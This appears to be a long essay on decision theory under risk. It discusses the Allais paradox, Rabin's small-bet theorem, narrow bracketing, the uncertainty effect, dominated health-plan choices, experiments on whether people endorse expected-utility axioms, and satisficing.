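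People seem less persuaded by the long run than this suggests. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* (DeKay, Schley and colleagues, 2016) reports seven studies in which 2,391 participants chose gambles to play once, 10 times or 100 times. In one problem, each play offered $60 for certain or an 80% chance of $100. Over 100 plays, the certain option pays $6,000 and the gamble pays $8,000 on average, with about one chance in a million of paying less than $6,000. Repetition only weakened the preference for certainty in these studies, whereas earlier studies had found that it eliminated it. Prompting people to think about the long run made no reliable difference. Anyone who still takes the $60 on all 100 plays gives up $2,000 on average to avoid a tiny risk of ending up with less.

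### Rabin's theorem on small bets

Most people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. The usual explanation is that each extra dollar is worth a little less than the last. The LessWrong post *Risk aversion does not explain people’s betting behaviours* calls this explanation "spectacularly wrong" for small bets, because of a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000.

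Suppose a woman maximises expected utility and, however much money she had, would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Then the next $110 must be worth no more to her than the last $100, so each dollar she could gain is worth, on average, at most ten elevenths of each dollar she could lose. If extra dollars never become more valuable as she gets richer, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most ten elevenths of a dollar at the bottom. The same is true of each further $210. After 100 such ranges, when she is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than one thirteen-thousandth of what it was. Rabin showed that she would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount of money, however large.

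Nobody is like that, so diminishing value can't be the reason people refuse the small bet. Refusing costs $5 on average, so a feeling of certainty worth $5 could justify refusing once.

Rhoda can also refuse the bet without absurd consequences. If she values every dollar equally, she gives a weight of ¼ to the $210 difference between losing and winning, so the bet is worth −100 + ¼ × 210, or −$47.50. She needs a possible gain of more than three times the possible loss, whether the loss is $100 or $1,000. This is an advantage of Buchak's theory over expected utility as a description of cautious people, but it depends on Rhoda considering each bet by itself.

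### Many small bets together

The chance that two independent draws both reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does. Because Rhoda squares chances, she values a gamble at the average of the worse of two draws from it. For a single bet, the worse draw is usually the loss. For a large collection of independent bets, the two totals will be close together, so the worse one isn't much below average.

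| Number of bets | Average gain | Value to Rhoda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | −$47.50 |
| 10 | $50 | −$135 |
| 100 | $500 | −$92 |
| 150 | $750 | $25 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $3,127 |

Rhoda turns down one bet, and even 100 bets taken together, but accepts 150. If she considered each of 1,000 bets separately, she would refuse them all and miss a collection she values at over $3,000. Economists call it narrow bracketing when someone evaluates each decision on its own even though its result is combined with the results of others.

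Stuart Armstrong, who has written about decision theory on LessWrong, has argued that other rules behave similarly. The expected total from independent bets grows in proportion to their number, but the typical distance from that total grows only with the square root of the number. A hundred times as many bets therefore have a hundred times the expected gain but only ten times the spread. Unless a rule considers only the worst case, someone following it will accept a large enough collection of favourable bets.

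*Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma 2019) raises a dilemma for Buchak, who set out to defend ordinary cautious people, many of whom are cautious even when the stakes are small. If a cautious person is resolute and chooses among whole courses of action, she will choose approximately as an expected utility maximiser would. If she treats each bet separately, Buchak's theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk, because she will accept or refuse the same bet depending on how she groups her decisions.

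However, small bets barely change how Rhoda values a big one. Suppose she is offered an even chance of losing $100,000 or gaining $110,000. By itself, this bet is worth −$47,500 to her. If she already has the 1,000 small bets, adding it still lowers her total by about $46,600. Bets that tend to win or lose together don't even out either. The argument from repetition therefore works well against paying for comfort on a television but hardly applies to a single choice over millions.

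### Background risk

Uncertainty about the rest of life can affect even a large choice if the uncertainty is large enough. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney shows that this uncertainty can make the option with the higher average stochastically dominant, even when neither option dominates the other without it.

The Allais gambles illustrate this. Suppose the chooser's other wealth will differ from what she expects by $500,000 on average. It is equally likely to be higher or lower, and each further $500,000 of deviation is about 2.7 times less likely than the one before. For any total, she is then more likely to reach it if she adds 1B to this wealth than if she adds 1A.

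1B protects her better than 1A from the worst results, because she is only 0.74 times as likely to fall below some very low total. Having $1 million less makes falling below that total about 7.4 times as likely, but 1B leaves her without the million only one time in ten. The rest of the time it gives her $5 million, which almost rules out such a low total.

Since Rhoda respects stochastic dominance, she has to take 1B if she considers her total wealth. She also has to take 2B, since a coin flip that pays nothing on heads doesn't change the comparison on tails. So she no longer has the Allais preferences, although her attitude to risk is the same. Thoma and Weisberg had already questioned whether Buchak's theory fits the Allais choices once the rest of a person's life is included. In this case, no increasing function r would make it fit.

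The result depends on how likely extreme deviations are. If the chooser's other wealth followed a bell curve, the probability of larger losses would fall so quickly that 1A would protect her better against the worst of them, and neither option would dominate. The same is true if her wealth can't fall below some fixed level, for example because she can declare bankruptcy. The assumptions are more plausible for someone who cares about the total amount of good in the world, which nobody can predict within narrow limits, than for someone thinking about her own savings.

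She may also care more about losing this particular million than about losing a million gradually on her house or pension. Someone who turns down a guaranteed prize and wins nothing knows exactly what she gave up and when. Gains on her other investments don't reduce her regret, so if she would really feel a large and lasting regret, it can still be a reason to take 1A.

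## Dominated choices in experiments and in insurance markets

A person who considers one gamble at a time can end up with a dominated result even if nobody is trying to exploit her and her preferences satisfy every axiom. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman showed how easily this happens. They asked people to imagine two decisions, to read both, and then to choose one option from each:

- a sure gain of $240 (A), or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 (B)
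- a sure loss of $750 (C), or a 75% chance of losing $1,000 (D)

Most people prefer a sure gain to a gamble but will gamble to avoid a sure loss, so 73% chose A and D. The two choices look odd only when their results are added together.

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| B and C | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

B and C together are worth exactly $10 more than A and D, with the same chances. When Tversky and Kahneman offered people a choice between the two totals, everyone took B and C.

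### The same decisions for real money

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment at University College London, with pounds instead of dollars and the amounts divided by 100. They told participants a day in advance that they would receive £22 for coming, so that they would already think of the money as theirs and the losses would feel real. They also gave the choices, with the original dollar amounts, to a representative sample of Americans, who only imagined the prizes.

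| Group | Largest prize or loss | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| London, real money | £10 | 28% |
| London, imaginary | £10 | 34% |
| London, imaginary | £1,000 | 54% |
| London, real money, totals shown | £10 | 0% |
| US survey, imaginary | $1,000 | 66% |
| US survey, imaginary, totals shown | $1,000 | 6% |

Paying people made no significant difference when the stakes were small. But choosing A and D cost the London participants only 10 pence, which might be too little for someone to bother doing the arithmetic. The survey therefore included other pairs of decisions in which the dominated combination cost $50 or $75 on average. Between 40% and 50% of people still chose it.

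In the $75 version, the first decision was between winning $850 and an even chance of winning $100 or $1,600. The second was between losing $650 and an even chance of losing $1,550 or winning $100. Taking the sure gain and the risky loss gives an even chance of losing $700 or winning $950. The opposite choices give an even chance of losing $550 or winning $950. About 40% of people chose the worse combination when they saw the two decisions separately, and about 3% did when they saw the combined totals.

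In the one pair that did not fit, the dominated combination gave an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even, and the better one gave an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. Even when shown these totals, 29% of people chose the dominated one. A failure to add can't explain that choice, and Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that they have no good explanation.

In the other cases, people seem to have made a mistake that they stop making as soon as they see it. It is hard to find a taste that would justify choosing A and D. A dislike of disappointment doesn't justify it, because B and C together offer the same gamble with a little more money on every result. The two gambles were also settled together, so they fall outside the argument some economists make for treating risks separately. They argue that this can be rational when the results arrive at different times, because each piece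 of news brings its own pleasure or pain.

Poor arithmetic was not the main problem either. People who answered three mathematical questions correctly chose dominated combinations only slightly less often than the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that 89% of the people in the survey bracketed narrowly, although their statistical model assumes everyone has the same attitude to risk.

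### How narrow bracketing catches expected utility maximisers

Tversky and Kahneman's example relies on people being cautious about gains and adventurous about losses. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that much less is needed. Suppose a woman with $10,000 follows Bernoulli's logarithmic rule, on which an even chance of two fortunes is worth the square root of their product. She faces two unrelated choices and considers each by itself:

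- lose $1,900 for certain, or toss a coin to win or lose $6,000
- gain $9,000 for certain, or toss another coin to gain $4,000 or $16,000

The first toss would leave her with $4,000 or $16,000, which is worth $8,000 to her, so she prefers to lose $1,900 and keep $8,100. The second toss would leave her with $14,000 or $26,000, which is worth about $19,079 to her, so she prefers it to the certain $9,000, which would leave her with $19,000.

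She maximised expected utility both times, but her two choices together give her an even chance of gaining $2,100 or $14,100. The opposite choices would have given her an even chance of $3,000 or $15,000, which is $900 more either way.

The two tosses are the same gamble, with $10,000 added to both results of the second. She gave up $1,900 to avoid it in the first choice but refused to give up $1,000 to avoid it in the second, because she is less cautious at higher levels of wealth. If she had evaluated both decisions together using the logarithmic rule, she would have tossed the first coin and taken the certain $9,000.

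The general theorem works in the same way. An agent's risk premium for a gamble is the difference between the gamble's average payout and the certain sum she thinks equally good. Suppose that adding a fixed amount to every prize changes this premium. Then for any amount smaller than the change, there is a pair of independent choices in which a narrow bracketer loses that amount. The proof assumes that she can rank all gambles, prefers more money to less, and can match each gamble with an equally good certain sum. It doesn't assume that she maximises expected utility, so the theorem also covers many people with Allais preferences. The theorem doesn't apply to Rhoda if she values every dollar equally, because adding the same amount to every prize leaves her premium unchanged.

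The only expected utility maximisers who never make dominated choices when they consider decisions separately are those with constant risk aversion, who would pay the same amount to avoid a given gamble however rich they were. The result of one decision never affects what they want in another. But few people can want to be like this, because anyone with constant risk aversion who turns down the small bet in Rabin's earlier theorem must also refuse to risk $1,000 for an even chance of any gain, however large.

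Rabin and Weizsäcker consider an agent who brackets narrowly to some degree, giving some weight to the utility of her total winnings and some to the utility of each result by itself. Unless her risk aversion is constant, she will choose a dominated combination in some pair of choices, however small the weight on the separate results.

They estimate the typical survey respondent's preferences and calculate from them that a single pair of choices could cost her about $183, with every prize and loss within the range used in the survey. They don't estimate how often people face such pairs in ordinary life. But people make many unrelated decisions about money, and one bad pair makes the whole collection dominated.

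This kind of loss has a different cause from the loss in a money pump, which Gustafsson blames on the agent's preferences. The woman with $10,000 has preferences that satisfy all four axioms, but she loses $900 because she applied them to each choice separately. Obeying the axioms in each choice therefore doesn't protect her from dominated strategies unless she also adds up the results.

### How widely people bracket

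Choosing both A and D shows that someone hasn't considered the total, but other choices in Tversky and Kahneman's problem reveal little about how a person reached them. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) designed experiments in which a person's choices could rule out either that they considered the total or that they considered each part separately. Participants divided a budget in each of several parts of a decision, and only the total counted. Some invested money, some shared it between other people, and some shopped for fictitious goods whose cash value the experimenters had fixed in advance.

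In each of the three experiments, 40–43% of participants made choices consistent only with narrow bracketing, and 0–15% made choices consistent only with considering the total. The remaining participants' choices fitted neither exactly. When Ellis and Freeman assigned each person to the model that best predicted their choices, they classified 73% as narrow bracketers and 14% as people who considered the total. Very few were in between, so narrow bracketing looks more like a shortcut that people either use or don't than a mild preference for keeping things separate. In the shopping experiment, narrow bracketing can't be a matter of taste, because the experimenters set the value of the goods.

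Considering some risks together can help a person avoid dominated choices, even if she can't consider all of them at once. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, study someone with several sources of income who sorts them into groups, evaluates the risk within each group jointly, and then combines the results. She might, for example, consider her shares and rental property together but her salary separately. They show that larger groups make it easier to respect stochastic dominance. Smaller groups can also strengthen a preference for receiving income from one source instead of several when the probabilities of each total are the same, a preference that makes no sense for someone who cares only about the total.

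### Paying less for a lottery than for its worst prize

In 2006 Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu reported that people offered less for a lottery that paid either a $50 or a $100 gift certificate than other people offered for the $50 certificate alone. They called this the uncertainty effect. Because the lottery can't pay less than $50, none of the rules for favouring certainty discussed so far can produce the effect in a single choice unless they count feelings as part of the outcome. Rhoda, though cautious, would value the lottery at more than $50.

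Gneezy and his colleagues concluded that people dislike uncertainty itself and value a gamble less because of it. Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen instead attributed the effect to participants misunderstanding the question. Ondřej Rydval, Andreas Ortmann and colleagues, who also suspected misunderstanding, repeated three of the tasks with a physical lottery that people could see. They found the opposite effect, with participants offering more for the lottery than others did for its worse prize. Uri Simonsohn, however, reproduced the original effect in 2009 and found that most of his participants had understood the instructions and that the few who hadn't did not account for it.

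Newman and Mochon (2012) also reproduced it in *Why are lotteries valued less?* and tested whether fear of disappointment could explain it. If people dread getting $50 when they might have had $100, the effect should disappear when both prizes are worth the same, but it persisted.

| Lottery | Average offer for the worse (or equal) prize | Average offer for the lottery | Median offer for the lottery |
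|---|---|---|---|
| $50 or $100 at one bookshop | $40.55 | $22.59 | $10 |
| $50 or $55 at one bookshop | $43.61 | $13.25 | $5 |
| $50 at one of two bookshops | $40.32 | $14.21 | $5 |

People offered $26 less for a guaranteed $50 certificate because they didn't know which of two bookshops it would come from. The median offer of $5 looks more like the price people are used to paying for a lottery ticket than a considered taste for certainty. Even people who wanted to know the bookshop could hardly think that knowing was worth half the certificate.

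Newman and Mochon therefore tried a version without the word "lottery". They asked people what they would pay for a coach-class airline voucher when half the buyers would receive a free upgrade to first class. The average offer was $181, compared with $249 for an ordinary coach voucher. This gap is harder to attribute to a dislike of lotteries, but the median offers were almost the same, at $197.50 with the possible upgrade and $200 without it. Perhaps some people suspected a catch.

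All of Newman and Mochon's offers were hypothetical, and different people priced the lottery and the certain prize, so nobody had to justify preferring one to the other. Given this and the failure to reproduce the effect with a visible lottery, confusion about the offers is the more likely explanation in most cases, though a real dislike of uncertainty may account for some of the effect. These experiments don't show that anyone who understood both offers would turn down the better one.

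### Employees who choose dominated health plans

People can make a similar mistake with their own money every year when they choose insurance. In *Choose to Lose* (2017), the economists Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied the health plans that 23,894 employees of a large American company chose from a long menu. The plans covered the same care and differed only in their premiums and in how they split the bills between the employee and the insurer.

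The company had priced the plans so that almost every one with a lower deductible (the amount an employee pays before the insurance starts paying) was a bad deal. Suppose that cutting the deductible by $500 raises the yearly premium by $600. An employee who stays healthy loses $600, and one who falls seriously ill still loses $100, because the lower deductible saves only $500. Neither an employee's attitude to risk nor private knowledge of their own health can justify choosing the lower deductible.

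Most employees nevertheless chose a dominated plan. Their excess spending averaged about $370 a year, or 24% of the premiums for the plans they chose. Low earners were more likely to make the mistake, and most employees didn't move to a better plan the following year.

An employee might defend her choice by saying that she values the comfort of never facing a large bill, or that she has so little in savings that $50 a month is easier to manage than $500 at once. Bhargava and his colleagues tested such explanations by asking other people to choose between hypothetical plans. People often chose dominated plans even from a short, simple menu. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a poor understanding of insurance rather than an informed wish to avoid deductibles.

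So this is mostly an expensive mistake, and it seems unrelated to Allais preferences. Most of these employees seem to have believed that they were buying protection. An employee who knew that the better coverage could never save as much as it cost, and still wanted it, would be paying for a feeling, as some Allais choosers do.

### Whether people correct their Allais choices

People abandon A and D as soon as they see the totals. If they also abandoned the Allais choices once they understood the independence axiom, that would suggest that those choices are mistakes too. The statistician Leonard Savage, a defender of expected utility theory, made the Allais choices at first, but changed his mind after rewriting the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. In 1954 he wrote that in doing so he had "corrected an error".

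People in other experiments have been less willing to revise their choices. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 students arguments for and against Savage's sure-thing principle, under which an agent should ignore any event in which both options give the same result, such as drawing one of tickets 12–100. Most of those who had broken the principle kept their choices, but the sample was small and the prizes were imaginary. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, put Allais-type choices to 147 people for real money and then explained the appeal of the principle. They too found that people often kept the choices that broke it.

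Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion more favourable to the axioms. They first asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted certain rules to choose between gambles on their behalf. Six rules were standard axioms, and six were their opposites. For example, the opposite of transitivity says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. On average, about 85% of people wanted each axiom, and only about 10% wanted each opposite.

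Participants then chose between gambles, and wanting to follow an axiom did not make them more likely to do so. Whenever a participant broke an axiom she had asked to follow, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed her the conflict. She could change her choices, drop the axiom or leave both unchanged. The researchers later repeated the experiment online with 500 people, using only independence and its opposite.

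| Rule broken | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The overall figures suggest that people often regard their violations as mistakes. The evidence is much weaker for independence, the axiom at issue in the Allais paradox. People left nearly half of these conflicts unchanged, and the last two rows weaken the evidence further. Online, people who had asked for the opposite of independence changed their gambles to fit that rule just as often as people who had asked for independence changed theirs to fit independence. Since hardly anyone could have a good reason to follow the opposite rule, some people were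 probably complying with whatever rule was on the screen.

The online results also don't fit the idea that careful thought leads people to independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether participants check the first answer that comes to mind. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their gambles as to drop the axiom (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either.

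Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on one of the other axioms, which says that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice. They confirm that people want to follow the axioms. They find evidence that people regard their violations of that axiom and of transitivity as mistakes, but no such evidence for independence or stochastic dominance. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

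The results for dominance make this explanation plausible. Dominance was the most popular of Nielsen and Rehbeck's rules, chosen by 90% of participants, yet people left about half of their violations of it uncorrected. They probably didn't see that their gamble was the worse one, rather than having a considered taste for worse chances of winning. If so, their refusal to correct a violation of independence may not express a considered taste either.

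### Intentional violations

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design in ways that gave people a better chance to disagree with the axioms. They left out the absurd opposites of the axioms, which may have made the real ones look good by comparison. They let all participants, including those who had rejected an axiom from the start, reconsider all their choices. They also displayed the gambles so participants could see what each would pay on the same draw.

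A violation counted as a mistake if the person eventually endorsed the axiom and changed her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she rejected the axiom and kept breaking it. About 70% of the violations that could be clearly classified were intentional. The share was about 45% for stochastic dominance and 91% for branch independence, the axiom that a result common to both gambles should not affect the choice. The classic Allais choices break this axiom.

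Doing nothing takes no effort, so some people classed as rejecting an axiom may just have been tired. But in about 29% of the intentional violations, the person had originally endorsed the axiom and dropped it after seeing what it required. The result also depends partly on who is counted, since the intentional share for branch independence falls from 91% to 63% if only people who endorsed the axiom at the start are included.

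One of their dominance questions shows how much the display can matter.

| Gamble | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first dominates the second. Someone who compares them column by column may still choose the second, because in the last column the first pays nothing and the second pays €30. More than half of the participants chose a dominated gamble in at least one of two such questions. When another 112 people saw the same gambles as plain lists of prizes and chances, none did.

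The plain lists did not reduce violations of branch independence. People broke it slightly more often than before (47% against 40%), and 86% of the clear violations were still intentional. So the violations of dominance in this experiment depended on dominance being hard to see, while the Allais-type violations survived a change of format. Presentation still matters, though. Herweg and colleagues also describe an experiment by Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball in which people saw a one-stage gamble beside the same gamble in stages, and on average revised their choices towards independence.

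### Looking for signs of error

Asking people to endorse an axiom may be the wrong test, since someone can choose sensibly without having a view on axioms. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three other ways of finding choices that a better-informed or more careful adviser would change. They used common-ratio problems. In one, people chose between a certain $25 and an 80% chance of $30, and then between a 20% chance of $25 and a 16% chance of $30. As usual, people chose the safer option more often when it was certain, by about 15 percentage points.

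One method was to ask people to write down the chance and size of each prize, to check that they understood the gambles. They made an error in only 11% of cases. The reversal was stronger when they got everything right (15 points) than when they didn't (8 points), so misunderstanding the gambles doesn't explain it. But in similar problems that had a correct answer, the check missed about a quarter of the wrong choices.

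Another method was to ask people how confident they were. The reversal was 19 points among more confident choices, and the least confident choices showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the reversal is not an error that people half notice, since such an error should be more common among hesitant choices. Bernheim and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because people often say they lack confidence only because a gamble may turn out badly.

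The last method seemed at first to give the opposite answer. The researchers replaced each gamble with a bag of tickets that all paid the same amount, written as a calculation. Instead of an 80% chance of $30, every ticket paid 0.8 × $30, which is $24. Choosing the larger amount then required only arithmetic, yet people's mistakes produced a reversal of 14 points, close to the 17 points that the same group showed with real gambles. One could conclude that the Allais choices are also arithmetic mistakes.

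However, many people had not noticed that these bags involved no risk. When the researchers made this clearer, or counted only people who had understood it, the reversal mostly disappeared from the arithmetic problems but remained strong with real gambles.

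## When a procedure other than maximising serves the agent better

Some people who keep their Allais choices may be defending a habit more than a single choice. A woman who always takes the guarantee spends no time on odds, seldom regrets a decision and is hard to cheat. Occasionally she does worse than she would have by calculating carefully. The habit is a good one if its benefits outweigh those losses, and an expected utility theorist can make that comparison without asking her to calculate expected utilities herself.

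### Judging a decision and reaching it

Philosophers debating ethics drew the distinction that matters here, between an account of what makes acts right and a procedure for deciding what to do. Act utilitarians hold that an act is right if no alternative would have better results. Critics complained that nobody could live by this theory. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they had confused the account with the procedure.

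The paper, which also appeared in Polish as *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), sets out the complaints in detail. Someone who sees a man drowning and stops to compare the results of helping and not helping has in effect decided not to help. Worse, she seems unable ever to begin. If she must choose between A and B, calculating is a third option, so she ought first to calculate whether to calculate. But that is a fourth option, and so on. A rule of thumb such as "help people in trouble" doesn't obviously stop the regress, since she would still have to work out whether to follow the rule this time.

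If we separate the standard for judging acts from the procedure for choosing them, the regress is harmless. Jumping in was better than sitting down to think, whether or not anyone worked that out. Bales was writing about the actual results of acts, but the same holds for expected results. Given what the agent knew, jumping in had the higher expected utility, so she met the standard by acting on impulse.

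*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) discusses people who do better if they are not disposed to do what is best for them. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, and she believes that this is bad for her and therefore irrational. But if she cared less about the books, she would find her work boring, which would be worse. The theory that she should do whatever makes her own life go best therefore implies that she should keep a desire that makes her act against the theory. Parfit sees no contradiction, because the theory gives her the aim of a good life, and always acting rationally is at most a means to it.

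Parfit argues that a habit can be worth having even if some of the acts that come from it are irrational. His example is a man whose house is being robbed. The robber threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens the safe, and will probably kill the whole family if he does. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane. When the robber tortures him, he irrationally begs for more. Taking the drug was still rational, because threats no longer work on him.

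David Gauthier disagreed with Parfit about cases closer to ordinary life, and Parfit (2001) continued the argument in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. In one such case, a driver stranded in the desert offers a stranger a reward, payable once he gets home. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him, so both know that he wouldn't pay, and the stranger drives off. The driver would have been better off as a man who keeps his promises, just as the inventor with the patent would be better off if she could stick to her plan. But if Parfit is right, the value of being such a person doesn't settle whether it is rational to pay once he is home.

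Similarly, the woman who always takes the guarantee may have good reason to keep her habit even if it sometimes leads her to make a poor choice.

### What calculation costs

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected that his colleagues credited people with far too much knowledge of their options and skill in computing which was best. He proposed satisficing instead, in which the agent decides what would be good enough, searches until she finds it, and stops.

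Suppose a woman is looking for a flat, and there are 25 on the market. Each flat's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 points, and each viewing takes time and trouble equivalent to a loss of 2 points. She can go back to any flat she has seen.

| Way of choosing | Average viewings | Average value of the flat | Value after viewing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| See all 25 and take the best | 25 | 96 | 46 |
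| See 6 and take the best | 6 | 86 | 74 |
| Take the first worth at least 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| Take the first worth at least 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| Take the first worth at least 90 | 9 | 94 | 76 |

If she insists on the best flat, she gets a slightly better one but spends half its value finding it. A threshold of 80 does best because, once she has found a flat worth 80, another viewing is worth exactly the 2 points it costs. It has a one in five chance of turning up a better flat, and the improvement would average 10 points.

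The woman with a threshold of 80 is maximising expected utility if each viewing is counted as a loss of utility, but she doesn't need to have done the calculation. Any threshold from 60 to 90 leaves her within about 5 points of the best she could do, so a rough idea of what counts as a decent flat is nearly as good as the correct answer. This matters because real flat hunters don't know how the values are spread, and would need more viewings to find out.

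Calculation can also go wrong. In the comments on *Allais Malaise*, a reader said that he avoids mental arithmetic because he drops decimals and misremembers the rules of algebra. Carl Shulman suggested a pocket calculator or a spreadsheet. Whether the effort pays depends on the stakes. Let D be the difference in value between two options. If intuition finds the better one with probability g and calculation finds it with probability c, calculating is worthwhile when

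(c − g)D > the cost of calculating.

Suppose intuition picks the better option 80% of the time and calculation 90%, and that calculating takes two minutes, which are worth $1 to the agent. She should then calculate only if the better option is worth over $10 more than the other. She can rely on intuition when buying a sandwich or a bus ticket, but saving two minutes doesn't justify relying on it when choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million.

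### Procedures that are pleasanter to live with

Deciding can be unpleasant in itself. In *Pleasure, Utility, and Choice*, Mellers (2004) separates feelings about the act of deciding, such as anxiety when time is short, from the feelings people expect the outcome to bring. A long list of options can make deciding more unpleasant. Schwartz and his colleagues (2002) describe experiments in which people were more likely to buy exotic jam when choosing from 6 kinds than from 24, and were happier with their choice. Students also wrote better essays when offered 6 topics instead of 30.

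*Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006) is the best-known evidence on whether this matters in a serious decision. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz followed final-year students at 11 American colleges and universities through a year of job hunting. In November 2001, 548 students rated their agreement with 11 statements designed to distinguish "maximisers", who look for the best option, from satisficers. One was about checking other radio stations even when the current one is satisfactory. They surveyed the students again in February and May.

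| | Maximisers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the job accepted (1 to 9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Bad feelings about the search in November (1 to 9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Bad feelings in May (1 to 9) | 4.50 | 3.91 |

The maximisers earned 20% more than the satisficers, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for grades, subject and university rank. Yet the maximisers were less satisfied, even compared with satisficers who earned the same. They daydreamed more about jobs they weren't pursuing, and more often wished they had pursued even more jobs.

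These results don't establish that looking for the best job made the maximisers unhappy. Nobody assigned students a way of searching, and the maximisers already felt worse in November, when most of the search lay ahead. When Iyengar and colleagues control for that early mood, the daydreaming and the regret, the link between maximising and satisfaction shrinks by about two thirds, to a size that could easily be due to chance. Maximising may lead people to daydream and feel regret, which then makes them less satisfied with the job, or gloomy people may be more prone to maximise, daydream and feel regret. The comparison of salaries and satisfaction also rests on only about 125 students, who rated their jobs before they had started work.

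The questionnaire is another weak point. Answers to its 11 statements were only loosely consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.6, where 1 would be perfect). One statement was "When shopping, I have a hard time finding clothes that I really love". Someone could agree with that because she has high standards or because she finds shopping miserable, and in the second case it is no surprise if she finds job hunting miserable too.

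Even if the effect is real, it doesn't count against expected utility as a standard. A "maximiser" in this study is someone who searches hard. If half a point of satisfaction is worth more to a student than $7,430 a year, stopping early maximises that student's expected utility.

An agent who chooses a procedure for the sake of her feelings has to predict them. Mellers found that people do this fairly well for small bets, course grades and the results of pregnancy tests. They even seem to anticipate how strongly their feelings depend on comparisons. People felt slightly better about losing $8 when they might have lost $32 than about winning $8 when they might have won $32. But Mellers also describes a study in which assistant professors who failed to get tenure were much happier than they had expected. Missing a million dollars is more like missing tenure than like losing $8, so an agent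 who takes 1A to spare herself years of regret may well be overestimating the regret.

### Protection from bad offers and bad estimates

An agent who insists on guarantees is also harder to swindle. Kadane (1992) argues in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation* that the Allais choices are not a paradox if the chooser suspects the person making the offers of trickery.

Suppose her utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 1.2, and that she sees a 10% chance that the dealer will rig any draw he can so that she gets nothing. He can't rig 1A, because it involves no draw.

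| Gamble | Value if the dealer is honest | Value with a 10% chance that he cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | 1.08 | 0.972 |
| 2A | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2B | 0.54 | 0.486 |

She takes 1A and 2B, and she maximises expected utility both times. Any suspicion above about 7.4% is enough.

She also doesn't lose two pennies to Yudkowsky's switch, because her apparent preference for certainty is a belief about the dealer, which she revises when she learns more. If she thinks he might rig the coin, she learns from tails that he is honest, so she leaves the switch at B. If she thinks he could rig only the later draw, she never moves the switch from A.

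She may need to treat her own estimates the same way. If things she considers 90% likely happen only 80% of the time, what looks to her like 1B is worth 0.96, and she should take the certain million. Ideally she would correct the estimate. If she can't tell which of her estimates are too high, a general preference for sure things has roughly the same effect.

In *Allais Malaise*, Yudkowsky replies that someone who distrusts the stated odds has changed the problem and can get whatever answer she likes. This is a fair defence of the puzzle. But few real offers come with odds that anyone has checked, and a person used to such offers may stay suspicious in a laboratory, where suspicion is no use. It would not protect her, for example, if she could draw the ticket herself while a bank held the money.

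Some rules work only because the agent doesn't calculate. Parfit imagines people who can read one another's dispositions. Nobody would bother to threaten a person who always ignores threats, even when ignoring them makes things worse for her. If she weighed each threat, she would sometimes give in, and people would know it. For reasons like this, many philosophers who judge acts by their results still want people to decide mostly by rules. Hooker recommends this in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*.

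### Allais and the prudent person

Allais would not have wanted these defences, which all grant that expected utility is the right standard. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science* (1988), he called the paradox "paradoxical in appearance only" and attributed it to a preference for security when certainty is close at hand. He complained that von Neumann and Morgenstern considered only the average of the psychological values a gamble might bring and ignored their spread around it. The same complaint is behind Buchak's risk-weighted utility.

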